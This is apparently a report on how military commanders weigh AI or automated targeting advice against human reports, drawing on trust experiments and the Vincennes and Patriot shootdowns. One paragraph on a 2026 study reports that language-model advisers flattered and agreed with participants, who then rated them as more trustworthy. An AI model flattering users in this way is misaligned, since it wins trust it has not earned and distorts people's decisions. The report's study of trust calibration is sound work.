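*Leading the Convoy* partly tests whether age and experience lead people to favour machines, by comparing 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces, whose average age was 38, on the same task. The special operations group chose the map's route less often than the students did, though the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.11). The clearest difference was that a larger share of them took the third route, which neither adviser had recommended (*p* = 0.011). The operational aircrew in the French experiment, who also averaged 38, preferred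 the human. Age and experience therefore don't seem to create a general preference for the machine. Neither study varied the risk, so age and experience could still change how people respond as risk rises.

More recent evidence fits the 2016 results better. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI advice. In the one that varied both the risk and the source of the advice, people trusted the AI less relative to a human when the risk was high, but their stated trust changed more than their behavior. A commander who feels less comfortable with the software because lives are at stake may therefore act on that feeling less than expected. The feeling is not evidence about the vehicle, since higher stakes change the threshold for striking but not either source's error rates.

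### Workload and the form of the advice

In the 2016 experiment, students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. Pearson and colleagues suggest that overloaded people have little attention left for judging whether a tool deserves trust. The finding is uncertain because answers to the workload questions didn't agree well with one another. One question asked about physical effort, which was poorly suited to a task done with a mouse.

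The form of the advice may matter more than whether it came from a machine. The officer stated his recommendation aloud, while the students had to work out the map's recommendation by comparing routes. Pearson and colleagues concede that, for this reason, the map wasn't true automation. On a modern display, the machine's advice may take less effort to understand. A yellow box with a score takes a second to read, while a crew's account of a vehicle's axles, load and driver takes longer. An overloaded commander might favour the software as a result, though neither experiment tested this. Staff can reduce the risk by putting both reports in the same short form, which gives the identification, the main reason for it and the time of observation.

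### Perceived expertise and liking

People may also prefer an adviser who seems more expert. In *Who's the real expert here?* (2019), Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn described the human and automated advisers in a convoy task as more or less expert. Participants tended to trust the human more, even when the two seemed similarly expert, and trusted the machine more only when it seemed far more expert. Trust also strongly predicted which adviser people followed, unlike in 2016. In a version of the experiment with 200 participants, the advisers disagreed in only two of the eight decisions, so each person provided little evidence about conflicts.

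The preference for humans seems to depend on the human being an expert. Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability*, found that people screening airline luggage depended more on a "novice" machine than on a "novice" person. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, an online experiment with simulated medical X-rays, participants trusted a human expert more than an AI and an AI more than a human novice, though each participant had only one kind of adviser. A JTAC is a qualified specialist, so the results from the French aircrew may not carry over to a report from a new recruit at a checkpoint. A commander might well discount the recruit's report too much, since a recruit 50 metres from a truck can see pipes on it better than an expert two kilometres away.

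Descriptions of expertise can also mislead staff into favouring the machine, for example when a supplier boasts that its classifier learned from millions of images. If staff have measured error rates for the current conditions, they should use those instead of the supplier's description and the observer's rank. Otherwise they risk counting expertise twice, once in the measured rates and again as extra trust.

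Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, studied how the choice between advisers changes over time. Their participants screened X-rays with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many made little use of either adviser. Among the rest, those who liked the machine better than the person turned to it increasingly during the first half of the task. After that, neither liking nor trust was significantly related to whose advice they followed.

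According to Marchand and colleagues, participants in that experiment favoured the machine at first and moved towards the human as they gained experience. The French experiment couldn't detect such a shift because it gave participants no feedback. Personal preference may therefore matter most when a unit has just received a new system and nobody has seen it succeed or fail. Staff are also least likely to have their own data on error rates then, so a commander should be especially wary of a strong first impression.

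### Whether the results apply to newer AI

The convoy and X-ray experiments tested attitudes to older aids. One of the "machines" was a map, and none could answer questions or explain a label. The French experiment called its machine an AI, but participants saw only a name, a reliability figure and a picture. Since then, many people have started using AI systems every day, and their attitudes may have become more or less favourable.

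Research from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle this, because there still seem to be no two-adviser experiments in which military personnel used a current AI system. Fike and colleagues found that even civilian studies rarely set an AI system's advice directly against a human's. An online investment study with 804 participants did, and found that people with favourable attitudes to either algorithms or human experts were more inclined to follow that type of adviser. But the study measured what participants intended to do, and in the convoy experiments intentions were a poor guide to what people did.

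Some people rate AI advisers above human ones. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with either another person or a large language model. They judged the model more rational, trustworthy and convincing, even though both advisers recommended almost the same amount, about £36 on average. Neither changed how much participants gave. The models were more likely to flatter and agree with participants, who thought better of advisers that agreed with them. Image classifiers don't produce flattery, but a commander who questions targeting data through a language model, as Maven users can, might trust an answer more because it is pleasant to read.

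Other recent results still show a preference for human advice. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* summarises a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. People generally preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but rated AI advice just as highly when they were only bystanders. If the same is true in a headquarters, a commander and a staff officer could read the same two reports and favour different ones because only the commander has to give the order. The commander could therefore benefit from asking the staff officer which report is stronger before giving a view.

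Human involvement can also make an AI system's advice more persuasive without making it more accurate. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment in which a bank's customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from a human adviser working with an AI. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a human was involved, especially for riskier investments, but not because they believed the advice was better. An analyst's name on an AI label should make a commander trust the label more only if the analyst looked at the evidence and could have rejected the label.

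### Testing a headquarters for a preference

A headquarters can run its own two-adviser experiment instead of assuming that its officers resemble French pilots or American students. Staff would take pairs of conflicting reports from exercises in which they know what each object was, and rewrite them in the same form. Half the officers would see a given report labelled as the crew's, and the other half as the software's. If officers believe the report more often under one label, the label must be the reason, since nothing else differs.

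Testing an individual officer for a preference takes many trials. An officer with no preference will side with the same adviser in at least 12 of 16 evenly matched conflicts about 8% of the time by chance. The French experiment had only 16 such trials per person, which was enough to find a preference in a group of 37 but not in an individual. With 64 evenly matched conflicts, an officer who chose the crew 71% of the time would side with them about 45 times, which an officer with no preference would very rarely do.

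Staff should also include conflicts in which one source is clearly more reliable, because a preference reduces accuracy in those cases. They should show officers the measured error rates, allow them to answer "neither", and tell them afterwards what the object was. Some trials should allow five seconds and others several minutes, to test whether a preference disappears when officers have time to read the evidence. The exercise would still lack the fear and responsibility of a real decision, so an officer who showed no preference in it might still show one in combat. An officer who showed a strong preference would at least have a reason to ask, in a real conflict, whether the same report would be as convincing from the other source.

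## Check whether the commander is over-trusting or dismissing the machine

A commander who has watched the drone video may already believe that a vehicle under the trees is a pipe truck when the software labels it a launcher. The commander must then choose between their own judgement and the machine's, and can err by giving way too easily (automation bias) or holding out too stubbornly (algorithm aversion).

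The share of labels a commander accepts doesn't show whether the commander trusts the software too much or too little. Suppose the software's label differs from each of two commanders' judgments in 100 cases, and is right in 60 of them. The first commander accepts the label in exactly those 60 cases. The second accepts it in 60 cases picked at random, and so wrongly accepts about 24 labels and wrongly rejects about 24. Both have accepted 60% of the labels, so to tell them apart, staff need to know each commander's initial judgment, the software's label, the commander's final decision and what the object actually was.

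### Cadets, the public and a contradicting algorithm

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tried to count how often people over-trust an AI and how often they wrongly dismiss it. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet saw ten aircraft, had seven or ten seconds for each, and in most rounds could revise their answer after advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

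The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

These percentages are shares of all the trials, but the advice was wrong in only about half of them, so the chance of following wrong advice was about twice as high. A statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI estimates that chance at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

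The figures for not switching are harder to interpret because they may include cadets who were already right and had nothing to switch. The count of 516 trials is about what one would expect if the researchers had included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet. That would weaken Kahn and colleagues' conclusions that both groups often reject correct advice, and that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them readier to accept good advice.

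A rough correction is to count only the trials where people initially disagreed with the AI. About 258 of the cadets' trials would have contained correct advice. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly. If they did equally well in the experiment, and kept their answer whenever the AI agreed with it, they disagreed with correct advice in only about 59 of the 258 trials, and kept their own answer in about 30 of those, or half. The public got 52% right in practice, and the same calculation suggests they kept their own answer in about 80% of disagreements. On these assumptions, the cadets were better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the true figures could be quite different, but the published rates don't establish that the two groups are equally averse to AI advice.

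Rejecting the advice was also a reasonable policy. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so a cadet who always followed it would have been right about half the time, well below the 77% that cadets managed alone in practice. Participants didn't know this, but they may have noticed that the advice often didn't match the picture.

It's not clear why the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and were both more excited by it and more worried about its dangers. But in the statistical model, neither a person's background in AI nor their attitude to it predicted whether they would follow wrong advice. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets did, when most people had not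 yet used a chatbot. And identifying aircraft for a fraction of a course mark is quite different from deciding whether to approve a strike.

### A little experience with AI

The public sample came from a larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They scored each person's background in AI based on knowledge, familiarity and experience using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25% for people with middling scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest.

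Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the comparison holds, a short introductory course could make staff more likely to over-trust the machine, and a unit would need to train them well beyond that level.

The evidence for this is limited. People who switch more don't necessarily make more errors, because some switches are to correct answers. The far end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31, while the highest score was around 0.9, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. There is better evidence that a strong background in AI helps people who are bad at the task. Among participants who did poorly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose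 from around 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

Confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. Relying less on the AI after doing well is sensible if the confidence is deserved. But a commander who has been right about trucks all week in clear weather may be just as confident in fog, when trucks are harder to identify.

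### When a strike would also kill bystanders

Unlike the two aircraft surveys, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) asked people to approve an attack. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

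Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system. The researchers found no automation bias, and the preference for human intelligence disappeared when they gave participants more detailed information. Shereshevsky gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a headquarters can't use his account to estimate how many strikes the preference would change. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

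As with the French aircrew's preference for the JTAC, this is a bias only if participants had no good reason to think the AI less reliable. The link with collateral damage could arise even if people's trust in machines doesn't fall as the stakes rise. Suppose an officer thinks a target is 94% likely to be genuine when an analyst reports it and 88% likely when the AI does. If a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed target, the threshold for striking is 80%, and the officer approves a strike based on either report. If more bystanders make a wrongful strike nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and the officer approves a strike based only on the analyst's report. The officer trusts the AI equally in both cases, but the higher threshold falls between the two estimates, so the small difference in trust now affects the decision.

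If the Israeli result holds in real operations, the danger depends on whether the AI labels a target a launcher or a truck. A commander who distrusts the AI and doubts a "launcher" label will let some launchers go but will also spare some trucks. The same commander might doubt a "truck" label and strike. The Israeli experiments compared approvals of recommended strikes, so they provide little evidence about what commanders do when a machine recommends against one.

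### When people can see the target for themselves

In an Australian Army study, 81 trainee officers seemed to ignore the machine altogether. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had them play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance party with a remote-controlled weapon (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and either clicked a mouse to shoot the stranger or let the clip run. They were to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. In one scene the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of a real image classifier, and the labels were wrong in half of these clips.

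Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether participants decided correctly, with either sharp or blurred footage. Dobos and colleagues point out that people who fear AI in targeting and people who welcome it both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer paper on the same experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly straightforward situations in which people feel confident in what they see. But confident people could still be wrong. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper footage of the first scene, participants decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, so they would have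 shot most of the people carrying cameras. A label reading "camera" could have prevented many of those mistakes but apparently didn't.

With 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The estimated effect of a correct label in that footage was zero, but the margin of error is wide enough that correct labels could have raised the chance of a right decision from 50% to about 60%. The researchers also told participants that the labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues think some may have responded by ignoring them entirely. Because half the labels were wrong, ignoring them did not make decisions worse on average, but soldiers who reacted the same way to a warning about a good classifier would lose its benefit.

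### Why the fear of rubber-stamping may still be justified

None of these experiments found that military personnel mostly defer to AI, but accounts from operations are less reassuring. *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza* (Serhan, 2024) reports that Israeli officers said they sometimes deferred to programs that suggest bombing targets. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security quotes *Black Box Warfare* as citing reports that operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. An intelligence official quoted by the NZ Herald said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, but a signature doesn't show how long the officer looked or what they checked.

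The experiments and the accounts could both be accurate, because they involve different tasks. The cadets and the Australian trainees could see the aircraft or the stranger. An officer approving a name or a building from a database often sees only what the system provides, and has no independent judgement for the system to contradict.

A system's past accuracy can also lead a commander to over-trust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people follow a machine's mistakes more often when it has been consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 300 correct recommendations in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, so he or she may stop checking and miss a mistake.

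The aircraft surveys also didn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. If staff preparing the Minab strike expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, they made this kind of error. The cadets couldn't make it because they couldn't change their answers in rounds without advice.

Commanders using AI may also face many more decisions than the participants in the aircraft and Australian experiments, who made ten or twelve. To illustrate the change AI brings, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with a system that generates 50 in a day. The US military's 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran average one every 86 seconds across the whole force, a pace Georgia Tech (2026) attributes partly to AI.

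A heavy workload can lead an officer to rubber-stamp a system's recommendations without over-trusting it. Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong. A careful check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of the errors, while a glance takes one minute and catches 10%. An officer with 40 recommendations and 400 minutes can check each one carefully and will miss an average of 0.4 errors. If 400 recommendations arrive in the same time, an equally suspicious officer can only glance at each one and will miss an average of 18. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) treats speed as a threat to oversight, alongside cognitive bias and system error.

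Reluctance to trust the machine in a short experiment is weak evidence of how the same officer will behave on the fourth day of an air campaign. It may even be misleading if officers take more care than usual when they know researchers are watching. A commander who distrusts the machine and has a long list of targets could reject everything it suggests, but superiors would press for strikes to continue, and accepting a suggestion is quicker than investigating it.

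A headquarters could learn more from a long exercise than from another survey. Staff would run the real software for several days at a wartime pace and plant a small number of wrong labels, perhaps one in fifty, in both directions. They would then compare the share of errors officers caught in the first and last hours, and at 50 and 500 targets a day. If the catch rate falls as the load rises, the headquarters needs more people or fewer targets, and a lecture on automation bias will do little good. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An officer who follows such a procedure isn't biased, so the exercise should test the procedure as well as the officer.

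### Telling people how reliable the system is

Two older experiments tested the obvious remedy. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) had 24 people identify targets in a simulation using a device similar to IFF. The device returned "unknown" for everything except a friend with a working transponder.

The right response to "unknown" depends on how often targets labelled this way are hostile. The label is a strong warning if nine in ten are hostile, but almost no help if five in ten are. The researchers varied the device's reliability and told half the participants what it was. Those who knew adjusted their readiness to call a target hostile more appropriately than those who had to guess. This shows that disclosure improved how far people relied on the device, not that it made them better at recognising a target by eye. Participants'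 reliance on the device correlated with their trust in its answers, but not with how reliable they thought it was.

A briefing before a mission can't keep up with conditions that change during it. In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson therefore showed the identification device's reliability on the display along with the target's identity. Participants relied on the device more appropriately when one symbol showed both than when the two appeared separately. They also told targets apart better when a speckled pattern showed the reliability than when a pie chart did. In a second experiment, with still pictures, the pattern's advantage appeared only when reliability was low. A modern display could alter the yellow box itself as the scene shifts from open ground to trees, instead of printing a reliability figure in a corner of the screen.

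The reliability figure has to be true, because people respond to a claim of reliability whether or not it is deserved. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, although the "tested" advice was no more accurate. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration, which it would be in a real unit, where tested systems are usually better.

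In the nine-country survey, describing a system's extensive testing also had little effect on people whose general trust in AI was below the median. They had apparently made up their minds about AI before hearing about this system. Exact error rates might be more persuasive than a vague description, but the survey didn't include any.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the label

Another remedy is for commanders to write down what they think the object is before they see the machine's answer. If the commander has written "truck" and the software then labels it "launcher", the disagreement is visible and can be investigated, and the commander can't later claim to have thought "launcher" all along. The record also gives staff the first judgement they need to measure over-trust and dismissal.

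Every participant in the aircraft surveys answered before seeing the advice, so the surveys can't show whether answering first makes people more accurate. The researchers would have needed a second group who saw the advice before answering. The procedure might partly explain why cadets seldom followed wrong advice, and also why they were reluctant to follow correct advice. The screen reminded participants of their first answer just before they gave their final one, which could have discouraged them from changing their minds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the algorithm from ordinary confidence in a first answer.

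Writing down a probability might reduce this problem. A commander who has recorded "60% truck" can move to "70% launcher" with less embarrassment than one who has recorded "truck". The note should also include the reason, because "I can see pipes" is a stronger reason to resist the software than "launchers don't usually come this far south". Writing the note takes time, and it is useless if the commander has seen only the software's output.

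### Explanations

The Israeli experiments offer the most direct military evidence that explanations can reduce aversion to AI. Extra detail removed the gap in how participants treated AI and human intelligence and, according to the abstract, led them to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. Treating the two sources alike is an improvement if they are equally reliable, but this result doesn't show that participants approved more of the right strikes. An explanation that overcomes a commander's doubts about a correct label might also overcome sound doubts about a wrong one.

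In a controlled study from the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains US intelligence staff, experienced professionals were more accurate with AI agents that explained their recommendations better. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Those who didn't consider themselves experts were more likely to accept recommendations when the agent presented them differently each time. This is a reason to keep the format of a targeting display constant, since a change of layout adds no evidence about the vehicle.

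People may also fail to look at explanations that would help them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided explanations that might reveal discrimination against some borrowers. In a further experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate. Lending differs from targeting, but an officer under pressure to strike could have a similar motive for not opening a panel that might show a school 40 metres away. Such information should appear on the screen automatically.

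The content of an explanation probably matters more than its presence. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that prompt the user to verify the output independently do better. For the vehicle under the trees, "long chassis, 92% match" only rewords the label. The commander would have something to check with the crew if the system showed the image, the time the drone took it, the part of the vehicle that most affected the score, and the next most likely label. But reading all this would take a minute or two, which an officer with 86 seconds per target doesn't have.

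## Seek a third source, or decide in the seconds available

If the commander still can't tell whether the software or the crew on the ridge is right, another look at the vehicle could settle the question, but only if the new evidence could change the decision, doesn't repeat the first two sources' mistakes and arrives in time.

### When another look is worth the delay

Suppose a small drone can fly low enough to look beneath the trees. It calls 90% of launchers and 5% of trucks hostile, so its "hostile" report has a likelihood ratio of 18. At night, when the first two reports leave a 62% chance of a launcher, that report would raise the chance to 97%. By day, when the first two reports leave a 23% chance, it would raise the chance only to 85%, below the 90% threshold.

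By day, the commander would therefore hold fire whatever the drone reported, so sending it would make sense only if a fourth source might follow. Staff can calculate this before launching anything. Raising the probability from 23% to 90% requires a likelihood ratio of about 30, so a source with the drone's hit rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less.

At night the drone is very useful. In 1,000 such conflicts, about 618 of the vehicles would be launchers. Without the drone, the commander would hold fire and miss all of them. With it, the commander would strike 556 launchers and 19 trucks, and miss 62 launchers. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, the drone reduces the total harm from 618 missed launchers to the equivalent of about 230.

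At 62% the commander wouldn't strike anyway, so waiting for the drone doesn't give up a strike, though it does keep the crew exposed on their ridge.

Delay matters more when the commander is ready to strike. Suppose the crew and the software both report the vehicle as hostile in daylight, which makes the chance of a launcher 92%. Striking at once would hit about 84 trucks in every 1,000 cases. Waiting for the drone would cut that to about four, but the commander would miss 92 launchers that the drone misidentifies as trucks. Some launchers would also fire or drive off in the meantime. If hitting a truck still counts as nine times as bad as missing a launcher, waiting is better unless about three-quarters of the launchers would get away.

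These calculations assume that the drone's error rates are the same for vehicles that another source has already misidentified. Suppose the drone calls only 5% of all trucks hostile but 30% of the trucks that the software has mislabelled, perhaps because a bundle of pipes looks like a missile tube to both. If its hit rate is unchanged, its likelihood ratio falls to 3, and a "hostile" report from it at night raises the probability that the vehicle is hostile from 62% to only 83%.

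An unreliable label can still help with the search. *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018), which models how people look for information when automation may be wrong, argues that people should adapt their strategy to how reliable the information is, rather than simply accept or reject a recommendation. A commander might use the software's yellow box to decide where to send the drone, even if the label is too unreliable to justify a strike.

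### USS *Vincennes*: the recording and the crew's reports

Air defence allows the least time for any of this. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser destroyed the airliner with two missiles. Some 290 people were on board. Aegis, the combat system that links the ship's radar, displays and missiles, had recorded the flight. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares that recording with the crew's testimony.

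| | Aegis recording | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,400 feet when the captain turned the firing key | Descending in the last half-minute; several people remembered about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 to 450 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III only, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, as well as Mode III |
| Track number | 4474, then 4131 | 4131, though someone may have used 4474 later |
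| Identity | "Unknown, assumed enemy", then F-14, both entered by operators | F-14 fighter |

Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and the ship's crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used code 1100. The identification supervisor saw that code on a separate IFF display, though Aegis never attached it to the airliner. He had selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the area from which the display collected replies didn't move with the plane. That area stayed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and the investigators think a military aircraft on the ground there may have sent the code.

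The altitude error is harder to explain. The sailor who kept the captain's team informed about the aircraft reported that it was descending, although his console showed it climbing. He may have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or he may have read out only the range and been misheard. A Navy medical team suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfilment". The team arrived after the hearings had closed, so it based this explanation on testimony, without testing the sailor's perception.

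The reused track number, which Jatho and Kroll blame, is another possible explanation. *Vincennes* first listed the airliner as 4474, while the frigate USS *Sides* listed it as 4131. Aegis matched both numbers to the same aircraft and kept 4131. A British warship then assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft over 100 miles away. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) says that the captain asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the friendly aircraft.

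The official timeline doesn't include that question, and the investigators concluded that the data link between the ships hadn't mixed up the tracks. But a person could have used the wrong number even if the link worked. The recording shows an operator selecting 4474 for five seconds, when the aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, also explores a swapped number as a possible cause. The recording can't confirm a swap, because investigators couldn't recover what the captain and his closest advisers did at their consoles.

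### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeats a common claim that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The official investigation doesn't support this. Aegis had made no identification for the crew to reject. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. An operator first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" under a standing instruction for aircraft leaving Iran. After the Mode II report, the crew entered it as an F-14.

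Accurate measurements were available, however, and they fitted an airliner better than an attacking fighter. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The officer advising him on air threats had a readout that would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he passed on his colleagues' reports without checking it. This was closer to neglecting the system than to rejecting its advice. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

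Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft had left an airfield that fighters used, was heading for the ship, hadn't answered any warnings and could have attacked even at 13,000 feet.

The more often attackers climb this close to their target, the stronger Crowe's view is relative to Crist's. As a hypothetical example, suppose the other evidence made an attack 80% likely, and that at this distance 90% of airliners but only 10% of attackers would be climbing. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing would lower the chance of an attack to 31%, while a false report of a descent would raise it to 97%. If 60% of attackers would be climbing, the correct report would lower the chance only to 73%.

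### Evidence within the captain's reach

The captain, William Rogers, had told his superiors that he intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions typical of an F-14. He turned the firing key more than a minute later, when the aircraft was about 12 miles away. During the delay, Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing roughly 2,000 feet. This was useful evidence, but the large screens in front of Rogers couldn't display altitude, and he was watching the gunboats on them.

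Rogers also had a human report that contradicted the F-14 label: one of his officers jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. He raised a hand to acknowledge it, but there is no sign that anyone then looked for evidence to settle the question.

USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had its own radar and also recorded a climb. Two of its crew thought the aircraft was carrying pilgrims and said they had told the officer in charge, who didn't remember being told. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. According to Cox, Carlson believed it was an airliner but didn't tell *Vincennes*, because he assumed that the more advanced ship had a better picture. Sending his assessment would have taken seconds.

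The pilot's silence was weaker evidence of hostile intent than it seemed. *Vincennes* sent its warnings on military and international distress frequencies, but not on the air traffic control frequencies he was using. The investigators thought he was probably too busy to monitor the distress channel. The flight schedule couldn't show whether the aircraft was the airliner either, because the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

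Some of the pressure came from decisions Rogers had made earlier. Cox points out that Rogers had taken the cruiser into Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats, a fact the Navy at first kept out of the public report. Captains of other ships nearby thought his aggressiveness had created the crisis. The official investigation found that he had acted prudently on the information he had. That finding covers his decision to fire, and it doesn't rule out that he could have had more time and attention for the airliner if he hadn't pursued the boats.

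### A Patriot battery and a silent Tornado

Fifteen years later, on 22 March 2003, a US Army missile crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both people on board. The crew were operating a Patriot, an air-defence system whose computer classifies what its radar detects. It had displayed the Tornado with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and the aircraft was coming straight towards them. They had about a minute to decide whether it was a missile. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired.

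The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

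The missing IFF answer was also one of the computer's criteria, so if the crew took it as separate confirmation of the missile symbol, they counted the same evidence twice. It wasn't strong evidence either. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.

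How much the missing IFF reply and the missile symbol should have worried the crew depends on how many friendly aircraft were flying. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 2,000 friendly flights for every anti-radiation missile, that one friendly aircraft in 100 flies like a missile, and that 2% of those have a broken IFF. There would then be 0.4 silent, missile-like aircraft for each real missile, so the chance that the object is a missile would be 71%. With 20,000 friendly flights per missile, there would be four such aircraft and the chance would be 20%, although the crew would see the same thing on the screen.

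The battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer was likely to reclassify the Tornado as its path changed. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army article, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, but the crew did not have all of that time to decide.

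If the object had been a missile, though, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered general threats but not how to spot false alarms. The Ministry of Defence describes them as fully trained, while FlightGlobal calls them newly trained, and both may be true. The Register (2004) describes inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology but lacked equipment that could have helped them. It also mentions that another Patriot battery shot down and killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, as he returned to his aircraft carrier during the war.

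The people who set the criteria share responsibility for the Tornado's destruction, which followed from the settings, the training and the rules of engagement as well as from blind trust in the system. The crew had complied with those rules. A commander who wants crews to question a system has to give them a way to check it. The British recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. With both measures, fewer friendly aircraft would fail to answer IFF, so a missing reply would be better evidence of a threat.

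### USS *Gettysburg*

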